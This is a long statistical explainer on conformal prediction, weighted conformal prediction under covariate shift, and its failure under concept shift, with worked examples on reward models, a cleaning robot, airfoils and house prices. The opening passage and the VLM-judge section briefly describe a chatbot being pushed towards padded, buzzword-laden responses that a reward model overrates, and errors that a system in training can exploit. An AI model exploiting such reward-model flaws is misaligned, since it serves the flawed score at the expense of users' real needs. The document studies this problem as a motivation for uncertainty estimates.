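# Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift and its failure under concept shift

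## What does a conformal prediction set promise, and on what assumption?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single predicted value with a set of values. The set contains the true value with a probability that the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, trace the method to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s. It works with any model, accurate or not, and any distribution of data, provided that new cases resemble those used to calibrate the sets. If they don't, the stated probability may no longer hold. An extension, weighted conformal prediction, restores it when only the distribution of the inputs changes, but not when the relation between inputs and true values also changes.

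Such a margin would be welcome for reward models. A reward model is a learned function that rates a situation or an action with a number; for a chatbot, it rates a response to a prompt. Developers fit it to human judgements and then train the chatbot to produce responses that it rates highly. But it outputs a single number, with no sign of how reliable that number is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gives 8.0 to a short, useful answer and 20.0 to a long one padded with bold type and buzzwords. The training method compares each response with the group's average, here 9.0, so it pushes the chatbot away from the useful answer and towards the padded one. A wide interval around the 20.0, showing how far the true reward might lie from it,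 would at least have been a warning.

### The recipe

Call whatever the model receives the input, x, and the quantity to predict the label, y. Here the label is the true reward. The most widely used variant of the method, split conformal prediction, then goes as follows:

1. Fit a model f on one batch of labelled cases.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the input x badly. For numerical labels the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
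3. Compute the score on each of n further labelled cases that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration cases.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, return every label y whose score s(x, y) is no larger than the threshold.

With α = 0.1 and n = 19, (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, which is the second largest. Suppose the calibration cases are responses with known rewards between 0 and 10, and the scores are the reward model's absolute errors, the four largest of which are 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.7. The threshold is then 2.4, so for a new response that the model rates at 6.0, the prediction set is every reward from 3.6 to 8.4.

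Without the n+1 in the formula, coverage can fall below the target. With 20 calibration cases, the plain 90% quantile would be the 18th smallest score, and the resulting interval would contain the truth with probability 18/21, or about 86%. The formula uses the 19th smallest instead. The n+1 also handles samples that are too small. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which is infinite by convention, so the method returns every possible label.

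Any score gives the stated coverage, but the resulting set may not be useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates this with a score that is pure random noise. The set is then a random sample of the labels, just large enough to contain the right one at the stated rate. The absolute error is a better score, but it gives an interval of the same width everywhere, which doesn't suit a reward model that is reliable on some prompts and not on others. Pan and colleagues therefore train their reward model to output a series of quantiles, which divide the range of possible rewards into equally probable bands. Their score is the number of neighbouring bands needed to include the true reward, starting from the narrowest block. The interval is therefore wider where the bands are wider.

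(One step is harder for rewards than for, say, house prices. Calibration needs labels, and nobody observes a true reward. If the labels are human ratings, then the guarantee is about human ratings. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) takes a different route: it calibrates on people's observed preferences between responses, and from the resulting set of preference outcomes it derives a set for the relative rewards behind them. That derivation goes through a formula for how rewards produce preferences, and the guarantee requires the formula to be correct.)

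### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

Suppose the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The score function came from separate data, so it treats all n+1 cases alike, and their scores are exchangeable too. (The calibration cases are held out because a model usually fits its own training cases too well, which would make their errors smaller than the error on a new case.) Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Every ordering of the n+1 scores is then equally likely, so the new case's score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank.

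The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score ranks among the k smallest of all n+1. To see this, suppose the new score has rank k or lower. At most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set contains the label. If its rank is k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, the threshold is one of them, and the set misses. Hence

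P(the set contains the true label) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1).

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so this probability lies between 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1). In the example with nineteen cases it is 18/20, exactly 90%.

Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that coverage exceeds the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with another. If the scores come from a continuous distribution, that probability is zero and both bounds hold.

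The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the distribution. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and widens the sets, but the coverage is the same. The guarantee requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, an assumption that is easily violated. Pan and colleagues, for example, assume in their coverage theorem that a new response is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which they take from the same distribution as the reward model's training data. But they want intervals because a chatbot under training comes to produce responses outside that distribution, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those responses.

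### Coverage on average, for one sample, and at one input

The 90% in the example is an average over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and it is the only kind of coverage the rank argument guarantees. There are two stronger guarantees one might naturally want.

Users typically calibrate once and then keep the threshold, so they care about training-conditional coverage, the coverage of the one rule their calibration sample produced. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give its exact distribution. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (n+1)(1−α) and (n+1)α. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. About 42% of calibration samples therefore yield a rule that covers fewer than 90% of new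 cases, and about 8% yield one that covers fewer than 80%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation drops below 0.01. A user who wants to be nearly sure of 90% coverage can use a slightly smaller α, and the necessary reduction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The draws must be independent and not merely exchangeable, because otherwise the sample quantiles need not settle near the true ones.

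The more ambitious wish is for coverage at a given input:

P(the set contains the true label | the input is x) ≥ 1−α, for every x.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use a medical example to explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage. A doctor gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. These intervals can be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients.

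Misses can also cluster where the model is most wrong. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tests conformal intervals around the marks that an AI judge gives to other models' outputs. The intervals contain the human mark in 99.8% of cases where the judge matches it exactly, 5.7% of cases where the judge is off by four points, and about 90% of cases overall. These cases are grouped by size of error rather than by input, so the result does not show a failure at any particular input. Intervals about three points wide were also unlikely to reach a mark four points away, and widening them to the nearest whole marks raises the 5.7% to 43.3%. Still, a large overestimate is the kind of error that a system in training can exploit.

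No method can guarantee coverage at every input without either making assumptions about the distribution or producing useless sets. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman showing that if inputs are continuous and the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, the intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

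Suppose a method covers the true label with probability at least 1−α at every input, whatever the data distribution. Take any input x and any label y, and alter the distribution slightly so that it produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws as before. Because inputs are continuous, the original distribution has probability zero of producing exactly x, so under the altered distribution x always comes with the label y. The method must then include y in its set at x with probability at least 1−α. But n cases from the altered distribution are indistinguishable from n cases from the original, except with probability at most nε, so under the original distribution the method also includes y at x with probability at least 1−α−nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y can be any label, the method must include each possible label at x with probability at least 1−α. Returning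 every label with probability 1−α and no label otherwise, without looking at the data, gives the same coverage.

The intervals must be this wide even for well-behaved distributions, because the method cannot distinguish them from strange ones at a single point. Weakening the guarantee a little does not help much. Barber and colleagues consider coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They prove that no method does essentially better than the crude approach of running ordinary conformal prediction at error rate αδ. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population therefore means using 99.5% intervals for everyone.

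Conformal prediction can give coverage within each group if a modest number of groups are fixed in advance and each has its own threshold, computed from at least about 1/α calibration cases. The alternative is to make stronger assumptions. Pan and colleagues prove a form of coverage at individual inputs, but only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, and only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and the distribution of rewards at each input has a single peak. They also use the width of each interval as a reliability signal for that one response. With a finite sample, that signal is only as good as the quantile estimates, and the conformal step does not guarantee its accuracy.

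### Three ways for new cases to differ

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) restates coverage at every input as coverage under every possible change in the distribution of inputs, provided the distribution of labels at each input stays the same. Such coverage is impossible in general, so the realistic aim is coverage under a particular change, and the kind of change then matters.

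Let P be the calibration distribution, which produced the calibration cases, and Q the deployment distribution, which produces the new cases. Lower-case p and q stand for the corresponding probabilities or densities. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same: q(x, y) = q(x) · p(y | x). For example, a taxi firm might predict a trip's duration from its distance and the time of day. If the firm wins an airport contract, long trips become common, but a 20-kilometre trip at eight in the morning still takes as long as before.

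In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given labels stays the same: q(x, y) = q(y) · p(x | y). For example, a clinic that diagnoses flu from symptoms sees far more flu in January than in October, though flu patients have the same symptoms in both months. The probability that a patient with a given symptom has flu therefore changes. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is about 30% if flu accounts for 5% of visits and about 67% if it accounts for 20%.

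In concept shift, the distribution of labels given inputs changes from p(y | x) to a different q(y | x), whether or not the distribution of inputs also changes. For example, a model fitted to rents from ten years ago faces concept shift because the same flat now costs more. The flu clinic also undergoes concept shift by this definition, but there the new frequency of flu is enough to update the probability that a patient with a fever has flu. There is generally no such shortcut for rents, so updating the model requires data from new leases.

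If the true rewards in new situations have the same relation to the inputs as before, a reward model's user can reweight the old calibration cases and keep the guarantee. If that relation has changed, the user can't detect the change from the old cases alone, and a prediction set built from them can miss the true reward every time.

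## How does weighting by a likelihood ratio restore coverage when inputs shift?

Suppose a cleaning robot has a reward model that rates the state in which the robot leaves a room. Its developers calibrate the model on rooms that human inspectors have also rated, and they treat the inspectors' ratings as the true rewards. Of these rooms, 90% are ordinary and 10% are under renovation. The model's absolute error is uniform between 0 and 1 in ordinary rooms and uniform between 0 and 3 in rooms under renovation. The robot then starts work in a building where half the rooms are under renovation. This is a case of covariate shift because the mix of rooms has changed but the inspectors would still give any particular room the same rating.

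If the calibration sample is large, sampling noise is negligible and the threshold follows from the two error distributions. For any t up to 1, the share of calibration rooms with an error of at most t is

0.9 × t + 0.1 × t/3 = 0.933t.

This reaches 90% at t = 0.964, so ordinary conformal prediction returns the model's rating plus or minus 0.964. That interval contains the true reward in 96.4% of ordinary rooms, but in only 0.964/3 = 32.1% of rooms under renovation. Coverage across all rooms is 90% while rooms under renovation are rare, but drops to 64.3% when they make up half of all rooms.

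The errors in each type of room are what they always were. The threshold is too low because the calibration sample contains too few difficult rooms, and the developers can correct for that by counting each difficult room more heavily. The right weight is the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more likely an input is at deployment than it was in calibration. For an ordinary room it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and for a room under renovation it is 0.5/0.1 = 5. With these weights, each type accounts for half of the total. For t between 1 and 3, the share of the weight that belongs to rooms with an error of at most t is

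0.5 + 0.5 × t/3,

which reaches 90% at t = 2.4. The wider interval covers every ordinary room and 80% of the rooms under renovation, so its coverage at deployment is 90%.

| Threshold | Ordinary rooms | Rooms under renovation | Calibration mix (90/10) | Deployment mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.964 everywhere (unweighted) | 96.4% | 32.1% | 90% | 64.3% |
| 2.4 everywhere (weighted) | 100% | 80% | 98% | 90% |
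| 0.9 in ordinary rooms, 2.7 under renovation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last row of the table shows that weighting isn't always the best remedy. Using a separate threshold for each type of room gives 90% coverage under any mix, and nobody needs to know the deployment mix in advance. The intervals at deployment are also narrower on average, at plus or minus 1.8 instead of 2.4. But separate thresholds require a few groups fixed in advance. Prompts and responses don't divide so neatly into groups, and a shift among them can involve many features at once.

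A better nonconformity score would also have helped. If the developers had divided the errors in rooms under renovation by 3, the scores in both kinds of room would have been uniform between 0 and 1, and the change in the mix of rooms would not have affected coverage. A shift in the inputs harms coverage only if the distribution of scores varies with the input.

### The weighted threshold

The general method comes from Tibshirani and colleagues. In split conformal prediction it changes only the threshold. For a new input x, calibration case i receives the weight

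p_i = w(X_i) / (Σ_j w(X_j) + w(x)),

where the sum runs over the n calibration cases. The new case has a weight too:

p_{n+1} = w(x) / (Σ_j w(X_j) + w(x)).

These n+1 weights add up to 1. The new case's score depends on its unknown label, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the 1−α quantile of the weighted scores, or the smallest t for which calibration cases scoring at most t have a total weight of at least 1−α. If w is constant, each weight is 1/(n+1) and the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, as in standard conformal prediction.

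The new case's own weight plays the same role as the "+1" in the unweighted formula. In a calibration sample of 100 rooms, 90 ordinary and 10 under renovation, the weights before normalisation add up to 90 × 0.556 + 10 × 5 = 100. A new room under renovation adds 5, so the threshold must cover calibration rooms with a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. The ordinary rooms contribute 50 and each room under renovation contributes 5, so the threshold is the ninth smallest of the ten renovation errors, provided that this error is above 1, as it nearly always is. For a new ordinary room, the required weight is 90.5, which gives the same threshold. By the rank argument, a new renovation error is no larger than the ninth smallest of ten others with probability 9/11, or 82%. Ordinary rooms are almost always covered, so overall coverage is about 91%. Without the new room's own weight, the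 required weight would be 90, the threshold would be the eighth smallest renovation error, and coverage would drop to about 86%.

With a smaller sample, the new case's weight can be large enough to make the prediction set unbounded. Suppose there are 40 calibration rooms, 36 ordinary and 4 under renovation, with a total weight of 40. A new room under renovation adds a weight of 5, which is 5/45 of the new total, or 11%. The calibration rooms have only the remaining 89%, so no finite threshold reaches 90%, and the prediction set contains every possible reward. In general, the set is the whole real line whenever the new case's share exceeds α (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*). With the same 40 rooms, a new ordinary room has a share of 1.4% and gets a finite interval.

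The weighted threshold depends on the new input x, even when the score is the absolute error. It never decreases as w(x) increases, so inputs that are much more common at deployment than in calibration tend to get wider sets. The extra width reflects a shortage of comparable calibration cases, not an estimate of the model's error at x.

The user needs to know w only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels when the weights are normalised. But w must be finite, which requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input possible at deployment must also be possible in calibration. If the developers had never sampled a room under renovation, they would have no errors from such rooms to weight more heavily.

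### Why these weights are the right ones

The unweighted proof relied on exchangeability, which fails here, because a room under renovation is more likely to be the new room than an ordinary one is. Tibshirani and colleagues replace it with a weaker property. Random variables Z₁, …, Z_N are weighted exchangeable, with weight functions w₁, …, w_N, if their joint density factors as

f(z₁, …, z_N) = w₁(z₁) · w₂(z₂) ⋯ w_N(z_N) · g(z₁, …, z_N),

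where g has the same value whatever the order of its arguments. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Otherwise the order matters, but only through the weight functions. Like ordinary exchangeability, the property allows the cases to depend on one another.

Covariate shift with independent cases fits this definition. Write z for an input and its label together. The n calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q, so their joint density is

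p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_n) · q(z_{n+1}) = [p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_n) · p(z_{n+1})] · q(z_{n+1})/p(z_{n+1}).

The product in square brackets doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so it can serve as g. The calibration cases have weight functions equal to 1, and the new case has the weight function q(z)/p(z). This is the point at which the proof needs the distribution of labels given inputs to be unchanged. If it is, then

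q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(x) · p(y | x)] / [p(x) · p(y | x)] = q(x)/p(x) = w(x).

The factor p(y | x) cancels, leaving a ratio w(x) that depends only on the input. The user can so compute the weights without knowing how labels depend on inputs and without any labels from deployment. If p(y | x) had changed, the factors would not cancel and w(x) would be the wrong weight.

The next step is to ask which of the n+1 cases is the new one. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe this step with a bag. Imagine putting all n+1 cases into a bag, labels included, and showing the contents to someone who doesn't know the order in which they arrived. Under ordinary exchangeability, each case has probability 1/(n+1) of being the new one. Under weighted exchangeability, the probability for case j is the total density of the orderings that put case j last,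 divided by the total density of all orderings. There are n! orderings with case j last, and each has density w(x_j) · g. Hence

P(case j is the new one | the bag) = n! · w(x_j) · g / Σ_k n! · w(x_k) · g = w(x_j) / Σ_k w(x_k),

where k runs over all n+1 cases. These are exactly the weights that the method uses.

The robot example offers a way to check this. Suppose the bag holds ten rooms, nine ordinary and one under renovation. The formula gives the renovated room a probability of 5/(9 × 0.556 + 5) = 1/2 of being the new one. A direct calculation agrees. There are two ways to end up with this bag:

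- The new room is under renovation and all nine calibration rooms are ordinary, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9⁹.
- The new room is ordinary and exactly one of the nine calibration rooms is under renovation, which has probability 0.5 × 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸.

Since 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, the two probabilities are equal.

We can now use these probabilities to derive coverage. The contents of the bag fix all n+1 scores. We assign each score its case's probability and define t* as the 1−α quantile of the resulting distribution. By the definition of a quantile, scores of at most t* have a total probability of at least 1−α, so the new case's score is at most t* with probability at least 1−α.

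The user can't compute t*, because it involves the new case's true score. The method computes a threshold t̂ instead, with that score moved to infinity. Fortunately, the move never changes whether the new score is within the threshold:

- If the new score is at most t*, then moving it to infinity can only raise the quantile. So t̂ is at least t*, and the new score is at most t̂.
- If the new score is above t*, then moving it further up leaves the weight at or below t* as it was. So t̂ equals t*, and the new score is above t̂.

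The prediction set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1−α, whatever the contents of the bag. Averaging over all possible bags gives the same bound overall. The argument holds for any finite likelihood ratio, however large.

### What the cancelled factor means in practice

Suppose researchers want to use a medical trial to predict how a patient would fare on a drug. Their labels come only from people who took it, who may be younger than patients in general. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, treat this as covariate shift and apply weighted conformal prediction. Here the assumption about labels is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who received the drug is unrelated to how they would fare on it. The outcomes of 70-year-olds who took the drug then have the same distribution as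 the outcomes that 70-year-olds in general would have on it.

In a randomised trial in which everyone follows their assigned treatment, the assumption holds by design and the researchers know the weights. A treated patient's weight is inversely proportional to the probability of treatment for patients of that kind. If the trial gives the drug to 80% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones, each older patient who took it counts four times as much as each younger one.

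Outside a trial, the assumption can fail without any sign of it in the data. Doctors may have given the drug to the older patients who looked fitter, without recording why. The treated 70-year-olds would do better on the drug than other 70-year-olds would, and weighting by age would not correct for it. The same could happen to the robot. If the reward model's input doesn't record wet paint, and wet paint is more common in the new building, then rooms with the same recorded features will have different true rewards there.

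### How close to 90%, and for whom?

Without ties, ordinary conformal prediction exceeds its target by at most 1/(n+1). Weighted conformal prediction has no such general limit. The threshold moves from one calibration score to the next, and each move can change coverage by that case's whole weight. If one case has a weight of 0.2, coverage can overshoot by a lot. Lei and Candès show that the excess is small when the weights are not too erratic. If there are no ties and the r-th moment of w(X) under P is bounded, for some r above 1, then coverage is at most

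1 − α + c · n^(1/r − 1),

where c depends on r and on the bound. For r = 2, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The larger r can be, the closer the rate gets to 1/n.

Randomisation can remove the excess coverage. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) analyses a version in which the user draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each new input. For each candidate label, the user adds up the weight of the calibration cases with higher scores, plus a fraction U of the weight at the candidate's own score, including the new case's weight. The set includes the label if this sum is more than a fraction α of the total weight. Coverage is then exactly 1−α, but two users with the same data can get different sets.

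Li also derives an optimal score, 1/f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the true density of labels at each input. Combined with randomised weighting, this score gives the smallest expected set size at deployment among all rules that keep their coverage under every weighted exchangeable distribution of the relevant kind. The likelihood ratio doesn't appear in the score because a shift in the inputs changes the threshold but not the order in which labels should enter the set. In practice users have to estimate the density, and a poor estimate leaves coverage exact but makes the sets larger than necessary.

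The guarantee is still marginal, so the robot's intervals can cover all ordinary rooms but only 80% of those under renovation. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that coverage generally varies more from one calibration sample to the next than it would without a shift, because weighting can make the estimated quantile noisier.

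Weighting can partly avoid the averaging over inputs, since Q need not describe a real deployment. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest choosing a Q concentrated around an input of interest, x₀, with weights that decrease with distance from it. The resulting sets have 90% coverage on average over new cases drawn from that neighbourhood. In the robot example, giving rooms under renovation a weight of 1 and ordinary rooms a weight of 0 produces the threshold of 2.7 in the last row of the table. This doesn't contradict the proof that coverage at every input is impossible, because the user has to pick x₀ in advance and recompute the rule for every other choice.

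### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that airfoils (wing sections) make in an airflow. The label is the sound level, and the five inputs are frequency, angle of attack, airfoil length, air speed and a measure of thickness. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, fitted a linear regression to one quarter, calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter (about 375 cases) and kept half for testing.

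To create a shift, they drew a second test set from the test half, with replacement, choosing each case with a probability proportional to

w(x) = exp(−x₁ + x₅),

where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ the logarithm of the thickness measure. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. It favours cases with low frequencies and high thickness. The scatter of the sound levels varies with both inputs, so there was reason to expect that the tilt would affect coverage.

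Each draw took a whole case, including its measured sound level, with a probability that depended only on the inputs, so the sampling could not change the distribution of labels given inputs. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the weighting, but it does not show how often real shifts leave that distribution unchanged.

| Test set | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
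| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The true weights restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed this to a smaller effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. When they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only that many calibration cases, coverage varied almost as much.

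For the last two rows, they estimated the weights with classifiers trained to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones. Logistic regression was well suited to this because it assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is linear in the inputs, which was exactly true here. The random forest, which makes no such assumption, did as well on average, but its intervals varied more in length, and some were much longer. In about 2% of cases, it also gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite weight. They therefore clipped the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no estimated weight could exceed 99. They did not clip the logistic regression's probabilities.

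They also applied estimated weights to the unshifted test set. With weights from logistic regression, coverage and interval length were nearly the same as without weighting. With weights from the random forest, both varied slightly more. On this small problem, at least, unnecessary weighting did little harm.

Weighting corrects the threshold but does not change the underlying model. The regression in this experiment was trained on unshifted data, and the weighted intervals were longer than unweighted intervals on unshifted data with the same effective sample size. Adjusting the regression to the new inputs might have shortened the weighted intervals, but the researchers left it unchanged for simplicity.

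Other groups have since reused the design. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) applies the same weights to a version of conformal prediction that outputs a probability distribution for the label instead of a set. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) compares another method, MVP, with weighted conformal prediction that is given the true likelihood ratios. MVP's coverage stayed significantly closer to 90%, with intervals of similar width, which suggests that some of the variation in the weighted method's coverage is avoidable.

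### Other data, and a shift that makes prediction easier

Unweighted intervals also lose coverage on data other than airfoils. *Robust Validation* (2020) reports tests of unweighted 95% intervals on nine regression datasets, with 50 random splits of each and exponential tilts of varying strength along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Even under small tilts, coverage frequently fell below 95%, sometimes far below.

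In the work on sketched calibration, Pournaderi ran a larger test of the weights themselves, using a more flexible model (gradient boosting) on 20,640 records of California house prices with eight inputs. Each of the 100 repetitions used 500 calibration cases. Under a tilt in a random direction, unweighted 90% intervals covered 82.0% of the shifted cases and weighted ones covered 92.2%. Some of the excess over 90% arose because 6.9% of the weighted sets were infinite and so always contained the truth. Among the finite sets, coverage works out at about 91.6%. With 200 calibration cases, the share of infinite sets rose to 13.4%.

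A second tilt in the same study favoured districts with high incomes, where the model's errors are smaller. This time the unweighted intervals were too wide for the new cases and covered 95.9% of them. Weighting lowered coverage to 90.8% and cut the median interval length from 0.75 to 0.52 in log price, although 9.2% of the weighted intervals were infinite.

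## Where do the weights come from, and what does weighting cost?

In the cleaning-robot example, the developers could calculate the likelihood ratio exactly because they knew what share of rooms was under renovation in each place. In a randomised trial, the ratio is known from the design. Most users have to estimate w(x) from data, so the exact guarantee becomes approximate. No method can avoid this entirely, because Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that any valid prediction set is infinitely large with high probability unless the user knows something about the shift in advance, such as the ratio itself.

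### Odds from a classifier

The usual approach needs a sample of deployment inputs, but no labels for them. The robot's developers would record rooms in the new building without asking inspectors to rate them. They would pool these rooms with the calibration rooms and train a classifier to estimate p̂(x), the probability that a room with features x comes from the new building. Tibshirani and colleagues use the odds as the weight:

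ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

By Bayes' rule, the true odds that x came from deployment equal w(x) multiplied by the ratio of deployment inputs to calibration inputs in the pool. This ratio is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the threshold.

Suppose the developers pool 1,000 calibration rooms with 200 rooms from the new building. The pool then has 1,000 ordinary rooms, 100 of them from the new building, and 200 rooms under renovation, 100 of them from the new building. A perfect classifier gives an ordinary room a 10% probability of coming from the new building and a room under renovation a 50% probability. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1/9 and 1, which are a fifth of the true ratios, 0.556 and 5.

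Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used, but the probabilities must be accurate, especially near 1. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. Probabilities are close to 1 for inputs that are rare in the calibration sample, where the classifier has few calibration examples to learn from.

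Estimating the weights is easier if the user knows what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to use a second hospital's data to form prediction intervals for its own patients, but won't disclose a sensitive characteristic such as sex. If the other characteristics have the same distribution among men in both hospitals, and likewise among women, then the likelihood ratio depends only on sex. The first hospital only has to report the share of its patients who are women, and nobody has to estimate a ratio over dozens of medical measurements.

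### What wrong weights cost

Lei and Candès bound the damage from estimated weights. If ŵ and w both average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage at deployment is at least

1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The reason is that ŵ is the correct likelihood ratio for some other deployment distribution, which we can call Q̂. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage of 1−α under Q̂. The subtracted term is the total variation distance between Q and Q̂, the largest amount by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. Coverage under Q therefore can't be lower by more than that. (The scaling matters here, although it doesn't affect the threshold. Pournaderi shows that for weights that don't average 1, the general bound loses its factor of ½.)

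Suppose the robot's developers believe that 30% of rooms in the new building are under renovation, when the true share is 50%. They use weights of 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for ordinary rooms and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for rooms under renovation, instead of 0.556 and 5. The average absolute error is 0.9 × 0.222 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, and the bound allows coverage to fall by half of that, or 20 points, to 70%. The actual coverage is 83.3%, because the threshold drops from 2.4 to 2.0, which still covers every ordinary room and two thirds of those under renovation.

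The actual loss is a third of the bound because the developers' mistake matters only to the extent that coverage differs between the two kinds of room. They have in effect moved 20% of the rooms from one kind to the other. At a threshold of 2.0, coverage differs by 1/3 between the two kinds, so the loss is 20% × 1/3, or 6.7 percentage points. Pournaderi proves a general version, in which only the part of the weight error that is related to the scores affects coverage. In one of his simulations, that part was about a tenth of the total variation distance.

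Lou and Luo (2026) express the same idea as a product in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*. Under covariate shift, their main error term is E_P|ŵ − w| times half the largest difference in coverage between any two inputs at the same threshold. In the robot example, that difference is largest at a threshold of 1, which covers all ordinary rooms and a third of rooms under renovation. The product is 0.4 × ½ × 2/3, or 13.3 percentage points. If the developers had used the score that divides errors in rooms under renovation by 3, the difference in coverage would be zero and the wrong weights would do no harm.

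This is a good reason to work on the score as well as the weights. Developers can use labelled calibration data to check how much the scores depend on the input, but they can't check the weight error this way because that would require knowing the true ratio.

### Methods that depend less on the ratio

Lei and Candès make the method doubly robust by changing the score. In the limit of unlimited data, coverage reaches 1−α if either the estimated weights or the estimated quantiles of the label converge to the truth. They estimate a lower and an upper quantile at each input, chosen so that a share 1−α of labels should lie between them. The score is the distance by which the label falls outside this interval, and is negative if the label falls inside. If the quantiles are correct, a share 1−α of the scores is at or below zero at every input, so any reasonable weighting gives a threshold near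 zero and the right coverage. If the quantiles are wrong but the weights are correct, the usual argument for weighted conformal prediction applies.

Yang and colleagues build the two estimates into the calibration step. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting coverage error as bounded by the product of the two estimation errors. Two moderately good estimates can therefore do better than a single good one, but with images both may be poor.

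Joshi and colleagues avoid estimating the whole ratio. Their threshold is a function h(x), which they fit to the calibration scores by quantile regression, a method that looks for the level below which a given share of scores falls. They add a penalty that pulls a multiple of the function, βh, towards w:

E_P[(βh(X) − w(X))²] = E_P[β²h(X)²] − 2 E_Q[βh(X)] + a constant.

The left side involves the unknown ratio w, but on the right side w appears only in a constant that doesn't affect the fit, because averaging w·h over calibration inputs is the same as averaging h over deployment inputs. The other two terms can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from the two distributions. With unlimited data, coverage at deployment is at least 1−α if w belongs to the family of functions from which the method selects h. Otherwise, there is a further loss that depends on how far w is from that family.

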